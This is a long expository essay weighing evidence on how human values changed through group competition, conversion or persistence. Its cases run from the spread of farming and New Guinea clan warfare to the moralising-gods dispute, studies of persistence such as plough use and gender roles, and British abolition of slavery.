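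Farming could have spread because farmers replaced foragers or because foragers copied farmers. Ancient DNA can help distinguish the two, because if foragers took up farming, a region's first farmers should genetically resemble the foragers who lived there before them. In most of Europe, the first farmers instead descended mainly from people who had farmed in Anatolia, and in Britain very little of the earlier foragers' ancestry survived. On the continent, the populations did mix, and farmers gained more forager ancestry over the following millennia. In the Near East, the early farmers of Anatolia, the Levant and western Iran were genetically distinct from one another, and each population descended largely from earlier people in its own region, so farming seems to have spread among them mostly by imitation.

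Replacement fits the selection model well, although it isn't clear from DNA whether the newcomers killed the foragers, infected them or had more children. Imitation is harder to classify. Foragers who start planting because their neighbours have taken the hunting grounds are changing their own minds, but competition has left them little choice.

Values about sharing and equality are the ones most often said to have changed. Anthropologists who have lived with mobile foragers often report that successful hunters must share their meat with the whole camp, and that people mock anyone who tries to give orders. A farmer who shared stored grain the same way would have nothing to sow in spring. So farming probably required more respect for property, and lasting property gives people reason to care about inheritance and whom their children marry.

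This is a sensible guess, but it relies on what anthropologists saw among foragers in the last two centuries. Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining the Rise of Moralizing Religions*, warn against treating such groups as if they showed how Stone Age people lived, because more complex societies nearby have affected all of them. Bones and seeds are good evidence that practices changed, but much weaker evidence of what people believed, such as whether a hunter 10,000 years ago thought his kill belonged to everyone.

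### Clan warfare in New Guinea

Ethnographers in New Guinea recorded much more recent contests, in which whole clans disappeared. Soltis, Boyd and Richerson (1995) used these records in *Can Group-Functional Behaviors Evolve by Cultural Group Selection?* to ask whether groups die out often enough for competition between them to spread customs that benefit the group. Turchin summarises their estimates in *The New Guinea Puzzle*. Among the Mae Enga, whom the anthropologist Mervyn Meggitt studied, 18% of clans went extinct in each 25-year generation. Rates for other New Guinean peoples ranged from 1.6% to 31.3%, with a median of 16.7%.

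To estimate how fast a custom could spread at these rates, suppose that only clans without it die out, and that all surviving clans are equally likely to split and fill the gaps. If a fraction $e$ of the clans without the custom disappear in each generation, the ratio of clans with the custom to clans without it grows by a factor of $1/(1-e)$ per generation.

| Unprotected clans lost per generation | Growth advantage of the custom | Years from 1% of clans to half |
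|---|---|---|
| 1.6% (lowest rate) | 1.6% | 7,100 |
| 16.7% (median) | 20% | 630 |
| 31.3% (highest rate) | 46% | 310 |

A custom that only improves a clan's chances would spread more slowly. If 12% of the clans with the custom die out per generation, compared with 17% of the others, the custom takes about 2,000 years to spread from 1% of clans to half. Based on the New Guinea data, researchers usually say that one beneficial trait needs at least 500 to 1,000 years to spread. At that speed, warfare between small groups could have changed many customs since the invention of farming, but it can't explain changes as quick as abolition or the spread of democracy.

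The word "extinction" is also a little misleading, because when a clan loses a war, most of its members typically scatter to other clans where they have relatives. Competition can still spread customs this way if the refugees adopt their hosts' customs quickly enough for clans to stay different from one another. But Turchin points out that although New Guinean clans die out often, cultural groups rarely do. Neighbouring clans of the same people probably agree about most of what matters to them. A war between two Mae Enga clans can't much change a value that all Mae Enga share, so the calculation applies only to customs on which neighbouring clans differ.

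ASU News' *Is human cooperativity an outcome of competition between cultural groups?* (2020) describes a study of four ethnolinguistic groups in which 10–20% of the cultural variation lay between competing groups, compared with typically less than 1% of genetic variation. Competition between peoples therefore has far more cultural than genetic variation to act on. People also felt obliged to cooperate with strangers who shared their norms, but this is weaker evidence that competition changed values, since the habit could have arisen just because such people are easier to deal with.

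Other fieldwork is less favourable to the theory. *Testing the cultural group selection hypothesis in Northern Ghana and Oaxaca* (2016) reports that evidence from two highly multi-ethnic regions did not support two of its central predictions, that the cultural group is the unit that evolves and that selection makes cultures more uniform. In a commentary from the same year, Santana, Patel and colleagues observe that less successful groups usually adopt only some of a more successful group's traits, and that the success may not explain which ones. Their example is religious syncretism, the blending of religions. A defeated people might accept the winners' god but keep their own festivals and marriage rules, so knowing who won the war would tell us little about the mix of values afterwards.

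The New Guinea estimates are valuable because few other numbers exist. They show that groups competed and how quickly some disappeared, but they don't identify any value that the surviving clans held and the lost ones lacked.

### War and the growth of large states

In *War, space, and the evolution of Old World complex societies*, Turchin, Currie and colleagues (2013) simulated competition on a much larger scale to predict where and when the largest societies arose in Africa, Europe and Asia between 1500 BCE and 1500 CE. They divided the map into squares 100 kilometres wide, and each square with farmland began as an independent community. A community could have any of several "ultrasocial" traits, which stand for norms and institutions that help very large groups hold together. These traits are a burden to maintain, so without war communities lose them more easily than they gain them.

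In the simulation:

- Communities attack their neighbours. A large state with many ultrasocial traits is more likely to win, and mountains help the defenders.
- A winner annexes the loser's land and sometimes replaces the loser's traits with its own.
- Horse-based military technology, such as chariots and cavalry, spreads outward from the Eurasian steppe. The more of it the attackers have, the more likely they are to wipe out the loser's culture.
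- States can fall apart, but ultrasocial traits make this less likely.

Large states should therefore appear first near the steppe, where war is most intense, and later spread farther away. The simulation accounted for 65% of the variation in a historical map of large states. Without the spread of military technology, it accounted for 16%.

This fits a simple model well, and later work supports part of it. Using statistical tests, Currie, Turchin and colleagues (2020) found in *Duration of agriculture and distance from the steppe* that large societies were more likely to evolve where people had farmed for longer and lived closer to the steppe. Random drift is also unlikely to explain the overall trend. *The cultural evolution and ecology of institutions* notes that societies have often become smaller or simpler, but increases in complexity have been more common, as expected if something were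 pushing in that direction.

*Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* (Bennett 2022) simulated the same three thousand years in more detail. To match the historical record, the model needed several regional advances in military and farming efficiency at the right places and times. Being able to choose those places and times makes a model easier to fit to the past. The need for these advances also suggests that much of states' success came from technology that rivals with other values could have used just as well.

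The main weakness of the 2013 simulation as evidence about values is that its cooperative norms have no counterpart in the historical data. The researchers compared simulated territory with real territory, but they assumed that cooperative norms help states win, that communities tend to lose these norms in peacetime, and that conquerors pass them on. The results would be identical if the norms were relabelled "skill at collecting taxes". The territorial fit is therefore decent evidence that war helped to create large states, but little evidence about whether the people in those states came to care more about strangers.

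War needn't favour cooperation, either. In *A Life-Cycle Model of Human Social Groups Produces a U-Shaped Distribution*, groups that fuse into larger ones come to dominate mainly because they outnumber their enemies. *Fortune Favours the Bold* (Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman, 2011) simulated states that differed in how accurately they judged their chances of winning, and the overconfident ones came to predominate. These results also depend on their models' assumptions, but they show that a theory of how war changes values has to specify what wins wars, which can't be determined from a map of empires.

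### The dispute over moralising gods

A *moralising* god punishes people for wronging each other, whereas many gods in history cared mainly about sacrifices and taboos. According to the Big Gods hypothesis, belief in moralising gods helped strangers to cooperate because it discouraged cheating even when no human was watching. Societies with this belief could therefore grow larger, and competition between groups spread it. If so, belief in moralising gods should appear before societies become large and complex.

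Whitehouse, François and colleagues (2019), in *Complex societies precede moralizing gods throughout world history*, tested whether complex societies needed moralising gods to form. They used Seshat, a databank that codes what historians and archaeologists know about past societies century by century. The study covered 414 societies in 30 regions, with 51 measures of social complexity and four of supernatural moral enforcement, according to UConn Today's *Big Gods Came After the Rise of Civilizations, Not Before, Study Finds*. Moralising gods seemed to arrive after the sharpest rises in complexity, and mostly in societies of about a million people or more. Rituals that standardised religion across large populations generally came earlier. Whitehouse and colleagues concluded that complex societies didn't need moralising gods to form, although such gods might have helped multi-ethnic empires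 to last.

Beheim, Atkinson and colleagues (2021) found in *Treatment of missing data determines conclusions regarding moralizing gods* that 490 of the 801 observations in the analysis had no information about moralising gods. The original researchers had counted every one as a society without them, and hadn't mentioned this in their description of the methods. Most of the gaps were in smaller societies that left no writing. In Hawaii, for example, the gods first appear in the data only when Europeans arrived and could write about them.

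In the twelve regions that mattered most for the timing, the data contained only one confirmed absence of moralising gods before their first recorded presence, and other historians disputed it. When Beheim and colleagues moved each first appearance back by one century, the main result reversed. They estimated that the gods had probably emerged 600 to 1,400 years before the first dates recorded in the databank.

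The criticism of the original study is convincing, but the case for the opposite conclusion is much weaker, because data with almost no confirmed absences provide little evidence about when belief began. The critics also had a stake in the outcome, since they included Ara Norenzayan, a leading proponent of the Big Gods hypothesis, and six of them worked on a rival database of religious history.

Whitehouse and his co-authors retracted their article in July 2021. Retraction Watch reported that reanalysis had weakened their conclusions, but the researchers maintained that corrected analyses confirmed them. *Big Gods did not drive the rise of big societies*, a revised version with 309 societies, again placed moralising beliefs after the largest increases in complexity. Whitehouse, Francois and colleagues (2022) found the same order in *Testing the Big Gods hypothesis with global historical data*,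 which they describe as a corrected and extended version of the retracted article.

In their 2021 study, Turchin and colleagues also examined cause and effect. They recorded features such as whether punishment was certain, whether it applied to rulers and whether commoners believed in it, and combined seven of these into one score. Nineteen regions crossed a threshold of complexity that corresponds to about 200,000 people. The shift to strongly moralising religion came, on average, about 300 years later.

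They then checked whether a region's religion in one century helped predict its complexity in the next, after allowing for earlier complexity, military technology, cavalry and farm productivity. The estimated effect was slightly negative and not statistically significant. Complexity didn't predict moralising religion either. Warfare and farming predicted both, so the researchers concluded that the two rose together because they shared causes.

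In reply to the complaint about missing data, the researchers left out societies whose beliefs were unknown. They also tried a looser measure that counted the first sign of any moralising element. This sign appeared on average about a thousand years before morality became the gods' main concern, but it still had no detectable effect on complexity. Their main analysis sometimes treated the absence of moralising beliefs in one century as evidence of their absence in earlier ones, reasoning that culture usually changes slowly without conquest or migration. They report that the result held when they handled the uncertainty in other ways.

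In the study's main model, the strongest predictor of how moralising a region's religion was in any century was how moralising it had been a century before, and decreases were much rarer than increases. This is what value momentum predicts, but researchers who fill gaps in the sources by assuming slow change will find somewhat more stability than the sources alone would show.

The reanalysis hasn't ended the dispute. *Coding, causality, and statistical craft* (Purzycki, Bendixen and Lightner, 2023) criticises every step of the reanalysis, from the production of the data to the reporting, and calls the question unresolved. *Seshat History of Moralizing Religion* (Reddish, Larson and Turchin, 2025) still describes religion's focus on morality between people as recent compared with belief in supernatural beings. Further studies from the same databank, Seshat, can't count as independent confirmation,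 and few others exist. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)* found that six of the eight quantitative works on social complexity that it reviewed used Seshat.

Scientific American describes a 2015 study of Austronesian societies in which big gods came after complex societies, but a broader belief in supernatural punishment came before them. A 2017 study of Viking-era Scandinavia had similar results. Whether religion seems to come before or after social growth may therefore depend on whether researchers count only powerful creator gods or any spirit that punishes thieves. Nobody has yet shown whether moralising gods helped societies grow.

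### Did the winners' values help them win?

A society's values may result from its success. Rich societies can afford priests, courts and charity, and the rulers of an empire have reason to teach their subjects to deal honestly with strangers. If wealth or power produces such values, any society that became equally rich or powerful would have developed them. The winners' values would then differ from the losers' even if competition had never favoured one value over another.

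Baumard and colleagues proposed in 2015 that moralising religions arose because growing affluence shifted people's motivations from grabbing and coercion toward self-control and cooperation. *Why did doctrinal religions first appear in the Northern Subtropical Zone?* treats the stages of religious history as responses to the need to manage larger and denser populations. Turchin and colleagues found that the association between moralising religion and farm productivity was strongest at middling levels of productivity, which doesn't fit a simple rule that richer societies moralise more. But they say their results can neither confirm nor refute the affluence theory.

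Their own explanation gives competition a larger role. They think military rivalry eliminated less cohesive societies and favoured institutions, including religious ones, that held people together. If they are right, competition did select for moralising religion, even though religion didn't make societies large. They concede that there is little evidence of a direct link between warfare and these beliefs, and that something that tends to accompany warfare might be the real cause. Threats from outsiders also make people more religious and stricter about norms, so a frightened population might adopt a moralising religion whether or not it helped them win, which would be conversion.

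So the objection rules out moralising gods as an example of competition changing values, at least on present evidence. The simulation of large states can't refute it, because its designers assumed that cooperative norms help to win wars. The New Guinea estimates don't address it, because they concern clans rather than the clans' values.

The spread of farming is still partly an example of competition changing values. Respect for property and rank may well have resulted from the farmers' way of life. The foragers of North America's Pacific Northwest coast, who stored large amounts of salmon, had nobles and slaves without growing crops for food, which suggests that storable wealth matters more than farming itself. But farming won the competition with foraging, and if it brought these values with it, competition spread them too. In those parts of Europe where farmers replaced most of the foragers,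 foragers' values would have become rarer mainly because the people who held them left few successors, even if those values had done nothing to cause the defeat. If early foragers cared about sharing as much as recent ones do, the amount of food that farming produced affected the future of that value more than arguments about fairness did.

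## Where have values outlasted the conditions that produced them?

Farming may also have shaped what people think women should do, and economists have tried to measure how much of that effect remains. In 1970 the economist Ester Boserup proposed that the effect depended on which tools people farmed with. Handling a plough, or the animal that pulls it, takes upper body strength and a strong grip, and a mother can't easily stop to look after a small child. Hoes and digging sticks are less demanding. So where people ploughed, men tended to work in the fields and women at home, and people came to see this arrangement as natural. The momentum model predicts that their descendants will still see it that way when they work in offices and factories.

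### Ploughs and women's work

Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn tested Boserup's idea in *On the Origins of Gender Roles* (2013). They matched records of 1,265 pre-industrial ethnic groups to a map of the 7,612 languages spoken today to estimate what share of each country's people had ancestors who ploughed. They then compared 165 countries, controlling for income and for older differences such as climate, livestock and political organisation. The share of women who were in the labour force in 2000 averaged 51% across countries, and it was about 12 percentage points lower where everyone's ancestors had ploughed than where nobody's had. The gap was about 9 points with many more controls, including religion and the sizes of farming and industry.

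Societies that already kept women at home may have been quicker to adopt the plough. To test this, the economists used the fact that wheat, barley and rye benefit much more from ploughing than sorghum and millet do. People on land suited to wheat were therefore more likely to plough, whatever they thought about women. Estimates based on this difference in land were consistent with the main results.

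Comparisons within countries gave less clear results. People in districts with more plough-using ancestors were more likely to say that men make better political leaders, but women there were about as likely to be in the labour force as other women in the same country. Survey districts are a crude guide to ancestry, so the economists also used census records of 4.5 million women in eight countries, which give each woman's ethnic group. Within the same district, women from plough-using groups were on average 4 percentage points less likely to be in the labour force. There was no clear gap in Mongolia, where people had lived mainly from herding, or in the Philippines, where the reason is unknown.

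All these results concern differences between groups, which can persist even while everyone's values change a great deal. Among American women aged 35 to 44, participation in the labour force rose from 25% to 46% between 1950 and 1970. That 20-year rise is larger than the whole estimated effect of the plough. Yet Alesina and colleagues found about the same plough effect in data from the 1950s and 1960s as in data from 2000. A forecaster who relied on momentum in 1950 would have been right about the gap between plough and non-plough countries, but badly wrong about how many American women would soon be in the labour force.

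### Mistrust after the slave trade

Nunn and Wantchekon (2009), in *The Slave Trade and the Origins of Mistrust in Africa*, studied mistrust that formed under much worse conditions. At first, slavers got most of their captives from wars and raids organised by states. As the trade went on, people began to kidnap and trick one another, and some sold friends and relatives, so anyone living in such a place had good reason to be suspicious.

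Nunn and Wantchekon combined a 2005 survey of Africans with estimates of how many people the Atlantic and Indian Ocean slave trades took from each ethnic group between 1400 and 1900. People whose ancestors' groups had lost more were less trusting. Because groups that were already mistrustful might have sold more of their own members, the researchers also predicted each group's losses from how far its ancestors had lived from the coast, controlling for how far from the coast respondents live now, and found the same result. This method assumes that living near the coast affected later trust only through the slave trade. That is debatable, because coastal peoples also had more contact with European traders and missionaries, but several checks supported the assumption.

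Mistrust is partly a belief about how other people behave, so it is less clearly a value than a conviction about women's proper place is. This case also tests momentum over a fairly short period, because the trade continued into the nineteenth century and only about five or six generations separate its last victims from the people surveyed.

### Pogroms in German towns

The longest of these tests comes from Germany. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's population between 1348 and 1350, and Christians often blamed the Jews. They attacked Jews in many German towns, but numerous other Jewish communities escaped. In *Persecution Perpetuated*, Voigtländer and Voth (2012) treated these pogroms as a sign of local anti-Semitism and looked at what happened in the same towns almost 600 years later.

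Towns with plague-era pogroms had more violence against Jews in the 1920s and gave more votes to the Nazi Party. After 1933, Voigtländer and Voth found, the authorities deported a larger share of these towns' Jews, mobs were more likely to damage or destroy their synagogues in 1938, and residents wrote more letters to the Nazi newspaper *Der Stürmer*. The researchers also checked whether these towns were more politically extreme or more tolerant of violence in general, and concluded that neither explained the results.

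The link was weaker in cities with a lot of trade or immigration. Immigration should weaken it even if every family passes on its views perfectly. Suppose a town starts more anti-Semitic than average, and that in each generation a fraction $m$ of its people are newcomers with average views. After $t$ generations, $(1-m)^t$ of the original difference remains. About 23 generations passed between 1349 and the late 1920s. Over that time, 79% of the difference would survive with 1% newcomers per generation, 31% with 5%, and 9% with 10%. The decline would be slower if newcomers adopted local attitudes.

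Trade is harder to interpret. Merchants who refuse to deal with outsiders lose business, so tolerant families may have prospered and gained influence, which would be selection. Regular contact with strangers may also have changed people's minds. Or trading cities may just have attracted more immigrants.

### When do people keep their traditions?

Giuliano and Nunn (2020), in *Understanding Cultural Persistence and Change*, tested a more general theory of when values last. Respecting tradition makes sense when conditions change little between generations, because customs that suited the parents will probably suit the children. If conditions keep changing, people do better to think for themselves.

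A simple model shows how this works. Each person either works out the best custom for herself or copies a random member of the previous generation. Working it out always succeeds but costs a fifth of what the right custom is worth. Copying is free, but every inherited custom becomes wrong when conditions change, which happens with probability $u$ per generation. If a share $L$ of people work things out for themselves, the average chance $q$ that a copier gets the right custom satisfies

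$$q = (1-u)\,[L + (1-L)\,q].$$

Copying works better than working things out when few people copy, because most customs are then up to date. As more people copy, more customs are out of date, and eventually working things out does better. The two strategies do equally well when $q$ is 80%, which gives $L = 4u/(1-u)$. So if conditions change in 1% of generations, about 96% of people will be copiers. That share falls to 79% if conditions change in 5% of generations, 56% at 10%, and zero at 20%.

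To test the prediction, Giuliano and Nunn measured how much average temperatures varied between 20-year generations from the year 500 to 1900. They then compared people across countries, across ethnic groups and among the descendants of immigrants. People whose ancestors had lived in steadier climates placed more importance on tradition, and their traditions had changed less.

Together with the German evidence, this supports a conditional form of momentum, in which values last longest in settled populations whose circumstances change slowly. In this account, the strength of momentum results from past competition, since people came to respect tradition where doing so gave them an advantage. A people who learned this respect over a thousand stable years would keep it for a while if the next century were unstable, but the theory implies that it would eventually weaken.

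People also have the least reason to change their customs when conditions are steady, so persistence then is weak evidence that they are committed to those customs. The descendants of immigrants are more informative because they no longer live in their ancestors' climate.

But the evidence from individuals is disputed. In a replication of *Understanding Cultural Persistence and Change*, Bertoli, Clerc and colleagues (2024) found major discrepancies between the article's description of its methods and its computer code. When they changed the code to match the text, the effect of climate almost always became smaller and statistically insignificant. Giuliano and Nunn replied that all their tables were correct and matched their replication files, and that the critics had chosen more restricted samples, for example by leaving out children under five. This reply only partly answers the criticism,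 because tables can match the code even if the code doesn't match the article. Giuliano and Nunn later published a correction, which Bertoli and colleagues say dealt with some of the problems.

### Neighbours resemble one another

A broader criticism applies to all four studies, because nearby places tend to have similar climates, crops, religions and opinions. If two unrelated things both increase from north to south, they will look connected. Ten neighbouring towns that resemble one another also provide much less evidence than ten independent ones, so a method that treats them as independent will overstate how certain the results are.

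In *The standard errors of persistence*, Kelly (2019) re-examined 27 persistence studies from leading journals. He replaced the historical variable in each, such as past plough use, with random numbers that varied smoothly across the map. In most of the studies, the random numbers often fitted the modern data better than the real variable did.

In a later paper with the same title, Conley and Kelly (2024) simulated pairs of unrelated variables in 250 imaginary towns. A standard test should find a significant relationship between them about 5% of the time, but it found one 38% of the time. In 8% of the simulations, the relationship looked so strong that chance should produce it less than once in 10,000 tries. When they made up smooth maps of plough use, the original plough study's method found about 30% of them significant.

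Conley and Kelly then re-tested one main result from each of 30 studies. They removed large-scale geographical patterns and treated the data as only a few big regional blocks. The table gives p-values for the four results discussed here. A p-value is the chance of seeing a relationship at least as strong as the one observed if none existed, and researchers usually want it below 0.05.

| Result | Observations in the re-test | Original method | With simple geographical controls | With the full correction |
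|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ploughs and women's work | 139 countries | below 0.001 | 0.045 | 0.18 |
| Slave trade and trust in neighbours | 17,644 people | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | 0.58 |
| Plague pogroms and Nazi votes | 320 places | 0.012 | 0.012 | 0.07 |
| Climate and importance of tradition | 72 countries | 0.011 | 0.28 | 0.07 |

Only two of the 30 results still had p-values below 0.05 after the full correction. The German result holds up fairly well, but Conley and Kelly couldn't distinguish it from a geographical trend plus noise in a further test that allowed for differences between regions. The two climate figures show how much the results depend on the choice of correction.

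The mistrust result held under simple controls but collapsed when the re-test added both a spatial correction and controls for three regions in and around western Nigeria, so the spatial correction may not explain the collapse. Slavers took very large numbers of people from this part of Africa, and a defender of the result could argue that the regional controls removed much of the real effect.

Alesina and colleagues had anticipated part of the problem. They got similar results when they compared countries only within continents, and when they left out Europe or sub-Saharan Africa, so the plough result is unlikely to come only from a contrast between those two regions. But neighbouring countries within a continent also resemble one another, and these checks don't correct for that. The comparison of immigrants' children could have the same problem, since their parents' home countries are also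 neighbours.

Conley and Kelly stress that their re-test doesn't show that the past had no effect. Their full correction uses so few regional blocks that only a very strong relationship can pass. They also tested only one result per study, and other results might do better. Voigtländer and Voth, for example, had evidence from synagogues, deportations and letters as well as votes. But all this evidence comes from German towns and relies on the same medieval pogroms, so a geographical pattern that distorted one result could distort the others.

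Researchers are still working on better methods. Kelly's *Persistence, Randomization, and Spatial Noise* proposes judging a historical variable by whether it outperforms random maps with the same spatial structure. *Using Multiple Outcomes to Adjust Standard Errors for Spatial Correlation* (DellaVigna, Imbens and colleagues, 2025) uses several outcomes to correct for the resemblance between neighbours. For now, the persistence literature as a whole is much weaker evidence for momentum than its original p-values suggested.

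### Missing values and missing peoples

No statistical correction can recover values that disappeared. Economists study the medieval roots of anti-Semitism because it still mattered in the twentieth century. Few would look for the modern effects of a forgotten medieval quarrel. If 20 beliefs divided German towns in 1349 and only two still did in 1928, careful studies of those two would find impressive persistence but provide no evidence about the other 18.

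Journals can make this worse if they prefer to publish positive results. Persistence researchers could once reply convincingly that the relationships they found were too strong to come from selective reporting. This is less convincing now that Kelly has shown how easily unrelated maps produce strong relationships.

Some peoples are also missing from the data. The 2005 survey in Africa couldn't include members of groups that the slave trade had destroyed or scattered. The plough study assigned ancestors by language, so the descendants of a people that gave up its language centuries ago count as descendants of whoever spoke the new one. Suppose that 100 peoples once had distinctive values, that 40 lost theirs when conquerors absorbed them, and that the other 60 kept 90% of theirs. A survey of the survivors would find 90% persistence, but the true figure would be 54%. This bias matters a great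 deal when comparing momentum with selection, because it removes the losers of past competition from the data.

Poor records can bias results the other way. If researchers misclassify some groups' ancestors, real differences between plough and hoe peoples will look smaller than they are. So reducing every estimate of persistence by a fixed amount wouldn't correct for these problems.

### Commitment or circumstances?

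A value may also last because the conditions that favour it persist. In many countries people still plough, and the plough may still give men an advantage in the fields. If so, present conditions could explain today's gender roles without any inherited values.

Alesina and colleagues suggest that a society that expects women to stay at home may pass laws that give them fewer property rights, which helps to keep them there. This counts as value momentum, because people with that belief built it into an institution. Such a society may also specialise in heavy industry, which offers women fewer jobs, so the society loses less by holding the belief. In that case, belief and circumstances sustain each other, and it is hard to say how much each contributes.

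Researchers can use migration to separate the effects of inherited beliefs from those of local conditions. Alesina and colleagues studied immigrants' children who grew up in the United States or Europe, where people from many backgrounds share the same laws and job markets. Those whose ancestors used the plough held less equal views about gender, and the women among them were less likely to work. Nunn and Wantchekon studied Africans who lived away from their ancestral homelands and concluded that most of the slave trade's effect on trust came from their norms and beliefs.

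These are the best evidence in either study that people transmit values and don't just respond to their surroundings. But migrants often settle among people from the same place, so their children may be responding to pressure from relatives and neighbours as well as to their own beliefs. The distinction hardly matters for momentum, since those relatives and neighbours hold the value too, but it matters for a forecast because a norm that depends on a close community could fade quickly once the community disperses.

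Many German towns expelled their Jews in the fifteenth century and had few or none for generations afterwards. If hostility towards Jews lasted through such periods, it is hard to attribute to continued competition between Christian and Jewish traders.

Strong incentives can still overcome an old pattern. Alesina and colleagues cite research on the north-eastern United States, where women had done little of the farm work because they were much less productive at it than men. When factories opened, many of these women took jobs there.

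### How far the evidence reaches

None of these studies measured a value continuously for 1,000 years. The German study covers almost 600 years but has measurements only near the beginning and the end. The climate study goes back to the year 500, but its early data are temperatures, not measurements of how much people cared about tradition. So there is some evidence that differences in values can last for a few centuries, but little that they can last for a millennium, and there are too few cases to estimate what proportion of values last that long.

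Even excellent data on the past 600 years would leave forecasts for longer periods very uncertain. Suppose that one difference in values shrinks by 1% per generation and another by 0.1%. After 23 generations, 79% of the first and 98% of the second would remain, and a historian with patchy sources might not be able to tell the two rates apart. After 10,000 years, less than 2% of the first would remain, compared with 67% of the second.

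Weak selection, which is slow but eventually decisive, is just as hard to detect. If half of a society holds a value that puts its holders at a 2% disadvantage per generation, and all children keep their parents' values and nobody converts, 39% will still hold it after 23 generations. A persistence study would probably count that as evidence for momentum.

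## What explains the rapid moral changes since the eighteenth century?

Some values have changed much faster than weak selection or ordinary losses between generations would allow. Wyman-McCarthy writes in *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future* (2023) that for most of the eighteenth century, Britons who thought about the Atlantic slave trade assumed it could not be changed. A small group in London began campaigning against it in the late 1780s. Parliament banned the trade in 1807 and slavery in the colonies in 1833, less than two generations after the campaign began.

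Selection predicts that abolition came only after slavery had become a handicap, with slaveholders losing money, land or wars to people who employed free workers. Conversion predicts that people turned against slavery while it was still profitable and accepted losses to end it. Momentum doesn't explain why slavery would end at all. Applied in 1750, the momentum model would have predicted that slavery would still be legal in 1850. This was true in Cuba, Brazil and the southern United States, but not in the British Empire. The model does predict, however, that a country that has written its opposition to slavery into law will keep opposing it, even at some loss to itself.

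### Did slavery stop paying?

The historian Eric Williams gave the best-known economic explanation for the end of slavery in Britain's colonies in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), writing that "overproduction in 1833 demanded emancipation". He argued that the Caribbean colonies had been declining since the American War of Independence, with poor soil, heavy debts and more sugar than their protected market could absorb, and that Britain was turning to free trade and no longer needed them.

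In *Econocide* (1977), the historian Seymour Drescher used trade statistics, which Williams had also relied on, to argue that the colonies were thriving. His title means that Parliament committed economic suicide by cutting off the colonies' supply of captives. Reviewing the debate in The New York Review of Books in 1988, David Brion Davis thought that Drescher had undercut a vital part of Williams's thesis. The Caribbean colonies' share of British trade peaked in the early nineteenth century and began its long decline well after Parliament had acted. British colonies were then producing over half the sugar that the North Atlantic nations consumed.

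Ryden (2001), in *Does Decline Make Sense?*, partly defends Williams. Both sides of the debate had used London sugar prices, which rose in wartime because freight and insurance cost more, and neither had corrected for inflation. Ryden collected the prices merchants paid in Jamaica, mostly in one parish, and found that they fell by more than 40% in real terms between 1795 and 1807. Many planters may therefore well have been in financial trouble when Parliament voted.

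But prices were unusually high around 1795 because of the revolution in Saint-Domingue (now Haiti), which had been the richest slave colony in the Americas, so measuring from that year exaggerates the fall. More importantly, the British planters' main competitors also used slaves. A glut of slave-grown sugar could ruin some slaveholders, but it gave no advantage to anyone who employed free workers, so it isn't evidence that competition favoured free labour.

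Later events suggest the opposite. Deaths outnumbered births among enslaved people in most of the Caribbean, and after 1807 British planters couldn't import replacements. By 1834 the enslaved population had fallen by about 25% in the newer sugar colonies and 11% in Jamaica, while planters in Cuba and Brazil kept importing enslaved people and expanded. After emancipation, freed workers rejected plantation conditions, and Britain brought in indentured labourers from Asia and Africa to save the estates. By 1850 British shoppers were buying cheap sugar from Cuban and Brazilian slave plantations.

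Selection is a poor explanation of why Britain turned against slavery. The historian Christopher Brown said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that he knows of no slaveholders anywhere in the Americas who gave up slavery because it no longer paid, though he accepts that it had become less profitable in some places, such as Barbados. Economic decline might have weakened the planters' lobby a little, but in the 1820s the lobby was still strong enough to write many of the regulations that governed it.

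### How a campaign began

Brown's own explanation, in *Moral Capital* (2006), starts with the Quakers. Enslaved people had always resisted, and writers since antiquity had felt the need to defend slavery, so moral doubts about it were old. But before the eighteenth century, free people objected to the enslavement of particular groups. Christians opposed enslaving Christians, and Muslims opposed enslaving Muslims, but neither group campaigned to end slavery everywhere.

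Quakers were pacifists and had no priesthood that could silence dissenters. In Pennsylvania they lived among slaveholders, and some owned slaves themselves, but the colony didn't depend on slavery as Barbados did. Barbados also had many Quakers in the late seventeenth century, but the few who objected to slavery there had no success. In the middle of the eighteenth century, American Quakers began to worry that they had abandoned their founders' ideals, and some proposed giving up slaves as a way to return to them. By the 1770s, a Quaker who kept slaves could lose his membership. This resembles the Discalced Trinitarians' return to their founder's rule, except that the Quaker reformers drew a conclusion their founders hadn't.

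Quakers were too few for their own growth to change British opinion. Brown thinks the American Revolution changed it. During the dispute, people on both sides of the Atlantic used slavery to discredit their opponents, and after Britain lost the war, some of the British elite wondered what had gone wrong with their empire. Opposing the slave trade became a way to show one's own virtue or the nation's. Evangelical Anglicans and Quakers took up the cause for their own reasons, and Thomas Clarkson, who first conceived of a national campaign, made it his life's work.

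Davis reports that almost 1.5 million people signed petitions for emancipation in 1833, and that signatures in favour outnumbered those against by more than 250 to one. People of all classes signed, including many with nothing to gain from the colonies' ruin. But most Britons had never owned a slave, and as Brown points out, they could take a moral stand on a distant evil while giving up almost nothing. The government later paid slaveholders £20 million in compensation, so even the people who lost most didn't bear the full loss.

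The economic historian David Eltis suggests a material reason why so many people found the arguments against slavery convincing. Earlier British writers had favoured low wages and harsh vagrancy laws because they thought the poor wouldn't otherwise work. By the late eighteenth century, workers wanted sugar, coffee and cotton clothes, and would work for wages to buy them. Employers at home then had less need for coercion, which began to look wrong in the colonies too. If he is right, slave-grown goods helped to create the attitudes that ended slavery. This would still be conversion, because people changed their minds without first losing out to anyone, but argument would not be its only cause.

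The campaigners also needed luck. Brown explains that the ministry that ended the slave trade came to power for unrelated reasons, after the prime minister, William Pitt, died, and lasted only a year. Emancipation followed the Reform Act of 1832, which was meant to change how Britain elected its Parliament. A lobby that kept trying for almost 50 years had a good chance of being active when such opportunities came.

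### How abolition spread

Persuasion played a smaller part in the spread of abolition beyond Britain. According to Eltis, Britain spent about £12 million between 1816 and 1865 suppressing other countries' slave trades. It patrolled the African coast, raided trading posts, bribed and threatened governments into signing treaties, helped set up international courts to deal with captured ships, and sent cruisers into Brazilian waters. Eltis remarks that if the aim had been to raise national income, the navy would have done better to protect an illegal slave trade from Cuba to the American South.

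The immediate effect was modest. About 2.25 million captives still reached the Americas between 1811 and 1860. Eltis estimates that some 290,000 more would have crossed without British pressure, which implies that Britain reduced the traffic by about 11%. Davis thinks Eltis gave too much weight to the costs and too little to later effects, such as Britain's encouragement of foreign antislavery movements and the eventual disappearance of slave ships from the seas.

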